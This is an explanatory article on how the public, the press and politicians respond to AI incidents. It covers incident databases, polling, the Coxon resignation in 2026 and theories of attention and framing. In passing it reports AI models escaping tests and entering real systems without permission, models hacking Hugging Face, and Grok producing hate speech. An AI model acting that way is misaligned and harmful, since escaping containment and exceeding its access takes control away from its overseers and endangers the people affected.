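# Public and media response to AI incidents: how quickly attitudes shift and what drives backlash against developers

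## AI incidents and what the public thinks of AI companies

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms people, its developer has to respond publicly. The developer is the company that built the system, so if an insurer uses ChatGPT on its customer help page, the developer is still OpenAI. Reporters cover the event, and some readers come to think worse of the technology or the developer. A smaller number cancel subscriptions, sue, protest or vote accordingly. The developer issues a statement and occasionally withdraws a product. Pollsters, psychologists who run experiments on blame, and scholars of the news media have each studied parts of this process.

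### Incidents and hazards

The terms "AI incident" and "AI hazard" come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights (including labour and intellectual property rights), and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

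The definition of harm is broad. It counts psychological injury as damage to health, hate speech and disinformation as breaches of rights, and a company's own financial losses as damage to property. It includes deliberate misuse and can include training a model on proprietary material, even before anyone uses the model. The most severe category is the AI disaster, which disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources.

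One incident involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X. In July 2025 an xAI update relaxed Grok's safety filters, and users soon found that it would produce antisemitic text and praise Adolf Hitler. The harm was the hate speech itself, and screenshots of it spread across X within hours. xAI removed the content, temporarily suspended Grok's text replies and issued a statement. The episode is among the examples in *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

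A hazard can also be something less tangible, such as a warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the developer Anthropic, resigned and warned that the leading AI firms were racing irresponsibly toward systems that could threaten humanity. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, an entry in its online monitor, classes this as a hazard, although no system had malfunctioned. The entry's machine-written explanation is that no harm had occurred but the warning pointed to a plausible risk of it. Strictly, the definition covers AI development that could plausibly lead to harm, and a resignation is at most evidence of that. In practice, the monitor can list an insider's warning alongside a near miss on the road, provided that the press covers it.

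### How incidents get counted

That proviso matters for every statistic about AI incidents, because the two main databases both depend heavily on published reports.

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions, and human editors check whether AI played a large enough part in each case. It covers events in which AI caused harm or nearly did, so the OECD would class some of its "incidents" as hazards. The yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022. According to Stanford HAI, it reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, though the totals change as editors add cases to past years.

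The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses software to read and classify news reports. A news aggregator called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". A small language model removes AI-related events that appear irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority classification. For example, if two of the three articles on an apparent incident describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles, which the system chooses by the ranking of their outlets, and merges entries that look like duplicates. About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day, and the OECD gives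 the number that come out as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

Neither method can record a harm that nobody wrote about. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans toward English-language media and highly visible cases, and the OECD concedes that its monitor probably holds only a subset of incidents and that it does not verify the reports. Press attention can also raise the monitor's count. The monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, and its software is likely to mistake later ones for a separate event, so a long-running story may be counted more than once if the merging step misses it. The monitor also starts from events that carry an AI label, so if reporters begin to call ordinary online fraud an "AI scam", the count can rise without any increase in fraud. The OECD itself uses the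 data as a record of coverage. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how attention shifts among them.

The database total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, to 362, but it is a better measure of how many cases somebody noticed and wrote up than of how much harm there was. Harm has probably grown, if only because so many more people now use AI. Stanford HAI also reports a survey of business leaders, run with the consultancy McKinsey, in which the share of organisations that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both years. Among the affected organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey would also miss most harm to people who use a chatbot at home.

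### Attitude, salience and backlash

Public reaction can mean attitudes, salience or backlash. An attitude is how favourably a person judges AI or an AI company, as measured by a survey question. Salience is how important the issue is to that person compared with other issues. Backlash is hostile action against a developer, such as a boycott, protest, lawsuit or vote.

In Britain, people can hold negative attitudes toward AI without treating it as a top concern or giving it up. The negative effects of AI that people reported to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) included difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%). Yet in June 2026, AI was not among the three issues that adults most often called important, which were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%). YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half of Britons were using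 AI every week in the autumn. It would be a mistake to call the 81% figure a backlash, since someone can think badly of a product for years and go on using it.

### American opinion in late 2026

The best single overview of American opinion is Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published on Our World in Data, a research site with ties to Oxford. It compares five surveys that drew their respondents at random and excludes opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As a reason, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample.

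In all five surveys, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Pew found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In the latest survey, Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults in October for ABC News and The Washington Post. It found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, as reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). These included 17% who chose "extremely bad" and 2% who chose "extremely good". Among adults under 30, 65% thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

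The ratio of critics to enthusiasts is nearly six to one, as in Pew's survey, or closer to four to three, depending on which answers people could choose from.

| Poll, 2026 | The choice | Negative | Positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited, with a middle answer | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

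The negative share is about the same in the Pew and Ipsos polls, but the positive share is more than four times as large in the Ipsos poll. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Ipsos offered no middle option, and nearly everyone picked a side. Most of the people who would have chosen the middle seem to have given the positive answer instead. The comparison is rough because the polls date from different months and ask about different things, but it suggests that about half of Americans hold a firmly negative view and that many of the rest are ambivalent, with few enthusiasts.

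The wording of the middle option also matters. In January, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked Americans about AI's effects on society and offered "neither positive nor negative" as the midpoint. Only 18% chose it, half of Pew's share, and 26% gave a positive answer. Perhaps people find it easier to admit to mixed feelings than to none, though YouGov's use of an opt-in panel may also account for part of the gap. In the spring, YouGov's *AI* (2026) let people choose any number of adjectives from a list, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Because those shares overlap, subtracting one from another doesn't give a balance of opinion.

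Question wording can change whether a group appears to support or oppose AI. Pew found that 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI and only about one in ten were more excited than concerned, which makes them look hostile to it. In the October poll, however, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society and 47% called it bad.

Answers to questions about catastrophe are especially sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe the risk exists, which is reasonable, since people can hardly worry about a danger they think is zero. But it is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is. ABC News reports that 33% see a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Advocates for regulation and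 industry lobbyists will each accurately quote the figure that suits their case.

The respondents judged AI bad for society by 57% to 42%, but they split almost evenly on its effect on them personally, with 49% calling it bad and 50% good. Some evidently think AI is good for them but bad for society. An incident that happened to a stranger may add to people's worries about society without changing whether they think AI is good for them, and customers decide whether to cancel a subscription based on how AI affects them personally.

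It is therefore risky to treat the difference between two different polls as a trend. Even Pew's own question has changed slightly. In 2021 it opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", and the later version dropped both. Pew treats the answers as one trend. The ratio of concerned to excited people has since risen from about two to one to more than five to one, which is surely too large a shift for a few words to explain. But a wording change could explain a shift of three or four points after an incident.

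### What Britons think of the companies

Most of these questions measure attitudes to AI in general, not to the companies that sell it. The most useful evidence on attitudes to the companies comes from Britain. At the start of October 2026, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI companies, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants.

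An earlier YouGov survey provides a comparison for that number. In June, YouGov (2026) asked 2,051 British adults how they felt about several sectors, and 77% were unfavourable to tobacco, 62% to water and energy suppliers and 57% to social media companies. If the questions are comparable, AI firms are about as widely disliked as utilities and social media companies, but much less so than tobacco companies. Dislike may not stop people from using a company's products, since only 9% of the same sample said they did not use social media at all.

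### The view from other countries

Opinion differs outside the United States. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% agreed that such products make them nervous. People judged each statement separately, so at least 11% must have agreed with both. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. The interviews took place in spring 2025, well before the American polls above. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to inflate agreement, so the differences between countries are more reliable than the levels.

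The widest of these differences is in trust in government. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. An American who reads about an AI system that hurt someone is therefore much less likely than a Singaporean to assume that the authorities are handling it.

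### From an event to a company's answer

A harmful event has to pass through several stages before it changes what a company does, and it can stop at any of them. Newsrooms first have to cover it. Their stories then state or imply what went wrong and whose fault it was, which media scholars call framing. Readers may think worse of AI, for a week or for much longer, and they divide the blame among the developer, the business that deployed the system and the person who was using it. Older grievances over jobs, electricity and the power of large technology firms influence that judgement. Some of those who disapprove then act as customers, employees or voters. The developer has to decide whether to reverse the product or policy that caused the trouble, and what to say in public.

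## Why some incidents become national news and others do not

Few of the 362 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025 became national news. Comparing these incidents does not easily show why, because they differ in too many ways, from the kind of harm to the fame of the company. Warnings from industry insiders are easier to compare. Since 2023, some researchers have left leading developers and said publicly that the companies may lose control of what they are building. Their arguments are similar, yet one warning got more than 100 times as many views as another.

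### Five warnings with very different reach

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, compares five public warnings from people in the AI industry. The first came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. A year later Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman systems, resigned and complained on X that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and two days later Forlini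 (2026), also in Fortune, reported that the announcement had over 150 million views.

| Warning | Who gave it | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | A pioneer of the field | No comparable count |
| Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of a safety team at OpenAI | 6.1 million views |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Leader of a safety team at Anthropic | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Open letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees, some very senior | No comparable count |
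| Coxon, September 2026 | A researcher with four months at Anthropic | Over 150 million views in two days |

These figures are view counts from X, which records a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen. One person can be counted several times, and people who scroll past without reading are counted too. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon had reached more than 100 million "people" overnight, which is probably too high because of repeat views. Hinton gave his warning to The New York Times and the July letter was not a single post, so neither has a comparable view count. Still, Coxon's post got about 25 times as many views as Leike's, and the way X counts views is unlikely to explain that difference.

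The speaker's seniority doesn't explain the order either. Hinton went on to win a Nobel Prize, and the July letter's signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, while Coxon was 27 and had little public profile. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, an article for HuffPost Greece, listed nine other researchers who had resigned and issued warnings. Most of them are now obscure outside the field, so comparing only these five better-remembered cases probably overstates how much attention a resignation usually gets.

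### The Coxon resignation, day by day

The news that summer was already alarming. Huamani recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that a few days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders had warned that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase.

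On Tuesday, 8 September, Coxon posted that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had employed him, were racing toward self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded measured in the press were expressing fear in private. He did not report a new malfunction or any wrongdoing. In an interview the next day (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about the corners it might cut later.

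Within hours, Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the account, and Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

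The technology site The Next Web published Stanciuc's (2026) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, which included Hubinger's reply, at 07:33 UTC on Wednesday, or 3:33 a.m. in New York. The Associated Press report came out that afternoon, and PBS News Hour, a national television programme, opened with the story that evening. Axios put the post at over 115 million views that day. Coxon also told Axios in an interview that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company vested, or became his to keep. This made it harder to accuse him of talking up the company's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. The disclosure can't explain the initial spread, because the post was already famous when he made it.

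Politicians joined in within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators the following week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Lichtenberg judged none of the four earlier warnings had produced such a quick response from both parties. Voters appeared less united. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

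Much of what shocked people in September 2026 was a belief that prominent insiders had stated openly for years, but millions of people apparently had not heard it before. Hinton had for some time put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

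### Theories of how attention rises and falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem generally rises and falls in five stages, which he called the "issue-attention cycle". At first, specialists worry about the problem but the public takes little notice. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are confident that society can fix the problem if it tries. In the third stage, they learn how much a solution would cost and that it would often require sacrifices by those who benefit from the problem. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, others feel threatened by the subject and the rest get bored. In the final stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though usually more than it did at the start, and the agencies that governments created while interest was high keep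 operating.

Public attention to the risk of extinction from AI had already risen and fallen once. According to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, and legislators drafted bills to constrain the most powerful models. Then people started to use AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties, and largely stopped talking about the end of the world. The subject came back less than six months after the paper appeared. Such a revival is compatible with the last stage of Downs's cycle, but the cycle does not predict which event will cause one, and Sharma's resignation might have revived the subject just as well as Coxon's.

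Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to dangers that experts consider small, and weakly to ones they consider large. They compared news of a danger to a signal passing through a chain of relay stations. Journalists, scientists, campaigners, officials and friends each select part of the information from an accident or report, interpret it and pass it on, which can strengthen or weaken the signal at every step. Its strength depends on how much information there is, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. The public's reaction may then have further effects, such as lost sales or new regulations, which can spread from one company to its whole industry.

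An event that hurts few or no people can therefore have large consequences if the public takes it as a sign of worse to come. The standard example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which caused no known deaths but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. Coxon's post hurt nobody, but Hubinger added a number to it, reporters linked it to the summer's break-outs, and senators attached demands for legislation, so the signal grew at each station. However, the framework allows for weakening as well as strengthening, so after the fact it can accommodate almost any result, including one in which Coxon's post drew little attention.

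The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. This happens because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Kuran and Sunstein distinguished two motives for joining in. People who know little about a subject may reasonably treat other people's apparent belief as evidence. People may also say what others will approve of, or keep quiet when disagreeing would hurt their standing. Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who understand this process and try to start it deliberately.

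One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that developers built beside a chemical dump. Public alarm in the late 1970s led to evacuations and helped bring about a national clean-up law, although Kuran and Sunstein considered the evidence of harm to residents' health weak. As Lichtenberg points out, however, a cascade can spread a true warning just as readily as a false one. The fact that Coxon got 150 million views and Sharma about a million is therefore no reason to think Coxon more likely to be right.

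Concern for reputation may have kept some people inside the companies quiet. If executives had been playing down their fears, as Coxon alleged, each employee who publicly agreed with him made it easier for the next to do so. Hubinger, Marks and Benton did speak up in quick succession. But Hinton and Amodei had given similar odds for years without obvious damage to their careers, so the pressure to keep quiet can't have been very strong at the top.

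### An audience already hostile to AI

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry by the time Coxon posted. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was about five months old and data centres were not yet a political issue, but by September 2026 large majorities opposed having a data centre nearby. People who already resent an industry are presumably more willing to share a warning about it.

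Hostility does not appear to be the main cause, because later warnings did not consistently draw a bigger response than earlier ones. Sharma's warning got about a sixth as many views as Leike's, which came 21 months earlier. The July letter did not produce a similar political response, even though it came well after opinion turned against data centres, a shift Lichtenberg dates to February and March 2026. The wave of concern in 2023 also counts against this explanation. By Lichtenberg's account, there was no meaningful backlash for it to build on, yet the British government held an international summit on AI safety that November.

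Much of the hostility also concerned issues other than superintelligence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a backlash that, until Coxon's post, had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. People angry about their electricity bills may have no opinion on superintelligence.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a version of the argument that avoids this problem. He compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his view, events in 2026 dried the ground by convincing outsiders that AI was powerful enough to worry about. He mentions OpenAI's mathematical results and the incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This would explain why Sharma's letter faded in February while Coxon's post spread widely in September. But the employees signed the July letter after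 the models had escaped, and Altman gave his warning only days before Coxon did, so outsiders should have been nearly as ready to respond to them.

### Confirmation from a senior colleague

Axios wrote that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. This is plausible, because readers can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled or ill-informed, but that is harder when the person in charge of the relevant research agrees and puts a number on the danger. Hubinger's reply also gave reporters a second story. Weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, some people called the reply a communications blunder and others called it fear marketing. The argument about his motives gave people another reason to mention the original post.

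Such confirmation is probably not enough on its own to draw wide attention to a warning. When Leike resigned in 2024, Altman replied on X that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Altman was far more senior than Hubinger, yet Leike's post got only 6.1 million views. However, Altman had conceded only that his company should do more about safety, which is a much weaker claim than a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

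The July letter is harder to explain this way, because everyone who signed it worked in the industry and some had founded one of the companies. Perhaps it competed with too much other news. *AISN #78*, a newsletter issue from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, covered it alongside the escaped models, another open letter and nationwide protests against data centres. The request was also rather technical. A newspaper has to explain what supporting tools for pacing development means, whereas Coxon and Hubinger both wrote plainly that AI might kill everybody.

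Plain wording could explain much of the difference in coverage. Leike complained mainly about priorities inside one company. Landymore called Sharma's letter "cryptic and poetry-laden" in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Coxon's post was the bluntest of the resignation statements, but it was also the only one that a senior colleague bluntly endorsed, so the five cases can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the endorsement.

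The timing makes it even harder to tell how much Hubinger's reply helped the post spread. He replied while most of America was asleep, so the post had very little time to circulate without his support. Hourly view counts would show whether its growth sped up after he replied, but he may have replied because he saw it was already spreading.

### Chance amplification

An experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) shows how much luck can matter when people see what others have chosen. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting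 at zero, so the same songs had eight independent chances to become popular.

When participants could see the download counts, the most popular songs became more popular, and it was harder to predict which songs those would be. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, where the site listed songs in order of downloads. Quality still had some influence. The songs that participants liked best when they chose independently rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs when participants chose independently, first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another.

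X resembles the second version of Music Lab because it displays counts and promotes posts that are already getting a response. If luck decided most of the outcome, similar warnings should differ widely in reach, merit and seniority should have little to do with which ones spread, and experienced observers should fail to predict the one that spreads most. The five cases fit all three predictions. Lambert writes that nobody, including Coxon, knew that the post would spread so far. But any unidentified cause would produce the same pattern. Luck can't be measured here the way Salganik and his colleagues measured it, because they had eight worlds to compare and the events of September 2026 happened only once.

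Some critics doubt that luck played much part in the attention Coxon received, because he had prepared for publicity. He had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted. On the day of the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has published forecasts of AI catastrophe, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked safety campaigners to amplify the post, but has no proof. Goertzel (2026), a veteran AI researcher, goes further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He attributes the episode to a well-organised network from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long taken AI risk seriously.

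These people fit Kuran and Sunstein's description of availability entrepreneurs, but luck may have played a part alongside planning. Hinton also had a major newspaper ready for his departure, and campaigners presumably hope that every such resignation will reach the whole country. Organisation can explain why Coxon's post got a good start, but posts that start well don't usually reach 150 million views.

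The most likely explanation combines several of these causes. The events of 2026 probably made more people willing to share a warning of this kind, and then blunt wording, Hubinger's reply and luck determined which warning they shared. How much each contributed is guesswork, because only three of the five cases have view counts and no two of them differ in just one respect.

### How long the attention lasted

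Although Britons disliked AI companies, AI was not prominent in the news they remembered just before Coxon posted. A YouGov tracker asks people to name, in their own words, the story they have heard most about. On 6 and 7 September, 16% named the natural disasters in Nepal, 14% the controversy over the Reform UK party's funding, and 6% immigration. YouGov mentioned no AI story among the leading answers.

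Views of the post on X peaked almost immediately. It had over 115 million views on Wednesday and over 150 million by Thursday afternoon, so roughly three-quarters of its first two days' views had come by the Wednesday count. Such early peaks are normal on social media. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) found that a hashtag in Twitter's top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016.

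News organisations kept covering the story for longer. PBS News interviewed Coxon on national television on 17 September, nine days after he resigned (*As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, which was a new reason to interview him. HuffPost Greece published its article two days later and presented Coxon as the latest in a series of researchers who had quit.

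The headlines of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* give a rough idea of what came next. The 15 September issue led with the resignation. Two weeks later the newsletter led with a dialogue between the United States and China on AI. In October it led with an agreement between six AI companies and the White House, then with fears about AI-driven cyberattacks. The 10 November issue led with the success in the American midterm elections of candidates who favoured AI regulation. An AI safety newsletter should be among the last publications to move on from Coxon, so general newspapers had probably done so by late September too.

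The wider subject stayed in the news longer than Coxon's resignation. Several later headlines concern governments and elections, roughly where Downs expected an issue to go after the first alarm. These headlines don't show that Coxon caused the negotiations and campaigns they describe. The July letter, the escaped models and the anger about data centres all came before he resigned, and some of the negotiations and campaigns might have happened anyway.

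## How news coverage assigns responsibility

Reporters can cover the same AI incident accurately and still leave readers with different ideas about who was at fault. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous home remedy and a patient ends up in hospital, one article might focus on the patient's decision to trust the chatbot, another on the chatbot's mistake, and a third on the company's decision to release the chatbot. These are differences in framing, and media scholars have tried to measure how news organisations frame AI and whether the framing changes what readers think.

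### What framing means

The standard definition of framing comes from *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame may do all four or only some. During the Cold War, for example, American news often presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, their conduct as atheistic aggression, and American support for the other side as the solution. Entman calls this prominence "salience", which is different from the salience that polls measure.

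Omissions from a news story can affect readers' views as much as its contents. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American coverage offered a choice between going to war soon and trying sanctions first. Leading politicians did not argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy. Few people came to support it, and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it. Similarly, readers of a story about a chatbot's bizarre replies are unlikely to blame the developer for poor testing if the story never mentions testing.

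Wording can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. When the researchers said that one programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. But two articles about an AI incident usually differ in their facts as well as their wording, which makes it hard to tell what influenced the reader.

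### Single cases and general conditions

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested how television news affects whom viewers hold responsible for problems such as crime, terrorism, poverty and unemployment. Iyengar distinguished episodic news, which depicts a concrete event or person, from thematic news, which presents general evidence. In the work on poverty, some viewers saw a report about a particular person or family in hardship, while others saw reports from which the researchers had cut every glimpse of an individual victim, according to Ostfeld and Mutz's *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (2014).

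According to a summary by Springer and Harwood (2023), viewers of general reports about poverty tended to blame society, for instance failed government programmes or the economy. Viewers of reports about particular poor people were more likely to blame the poor. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that television's reliance on single cases leads viewers to blame private actors rather than the government. Politicians had generally assumed the opposite. Ronald Reagan complained when the networks interviewed "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job, because he expected viewers to blame the president.

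The evidence for Iyengar's conclusion is not very strong. The experiments used real news reports, so the two versions differed in many ways besides whether they featured an individual, and Ostfeld and Mutz note that the results varied a good deal. The conclusion also conflicts with research on aid to victims, which finds that people favour more help for one named victim than for a group with the same affliction, even when the name is the only thing that changes. Ostfeld and Mutz tried to reconcile these findings in an experiment on immigration policy with a national sample of white Americans. Stories about identified victims increased participants' support for victims who closely resembled them and reduced it for victims who did not.

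It is unclear what Iyengar's result implies for AI, because the private actors in the poverty reports were poor people, whereas an AI incident also involves a company. A story about one case could direct blame at the developer as easily as at the user. Research on punishment suggests that people are harsher on an identified wrongdoer than on an abstract group of wrongdoers. A story about a named teenager and a named company should therefore damage that company's reputation more than a general article about the risks of chatbots would, especially among parents. The general article may do more to persuade readers that the government should regulate chatbots.

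### Whom AI stories have blamed

In an early case, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it after it began to produce hateful posts. According to an opinion piece from the Illinois radio station WNIJ (2016), Microsoft first complained that some users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", and a vice president apologised a day later. In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) examined international press coverage of the failure. They found that news stories named Twitter users as the responsible party more than twice as often as they named Microsoft, and concluded that journalists had adopted the company's own reasoning.

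*Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) examined Austrian news from 1991 to 2018. In a random sample of 1,500 articles that mentioned robots, AI, algorithms or automation, 1,176 dealt with the subject in earnest. About 39% of these mentioned a risk, but only 14% held anyone responsible for a problem or for solving it. The share with a claim about responsibility rose over time, to one in four by 2018.

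When Austrian articles did assign responsibility, they most often assigned it to business. Companies and other economic actors were the subject of 45% of the 296 claims, politicians of 23%, and individuals, such as users, of 7%. This looks quite different from the coverage of Tay, but half of the claims about business came from business people, who were often describing their own responsibilities. An executive who promises to make self-driving cars safer, for example, accepts responsibility for improving them without admitting legal liability.

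More recent work on American newspapers also finds that individuals get a small share of the blame. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) analysed whom The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal held responsible for creating and solving the ethical problems of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The newspapers held society responsible more often than individuals. Blaming society may still be convenient for a developer, since it spreads responsibility over many people.

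### Caution in North American news

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared AI coverage in North America, China, India and the Middle East, using 12,924 English-language articles that 12 news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI, and the other 4,000 came up in the same search but were mainly about something else. Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to summarise the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. Human readers checked the keywords for 100 articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant.

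North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. Their morals leaned toward skepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and away from progress, prosperity and cooperation. The negative stories were concentrated in politics, law, media and entertainment, while stories about health care, computer chips and finance were generally more positive.

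Piper and Pearman argue that most of this gap exists because North American news is more negative in general. By their estimate, 33% of the region's AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. Among the articles mainly about other subjects, 41% were negative in North America, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. Once they adjusted for each article's sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points.

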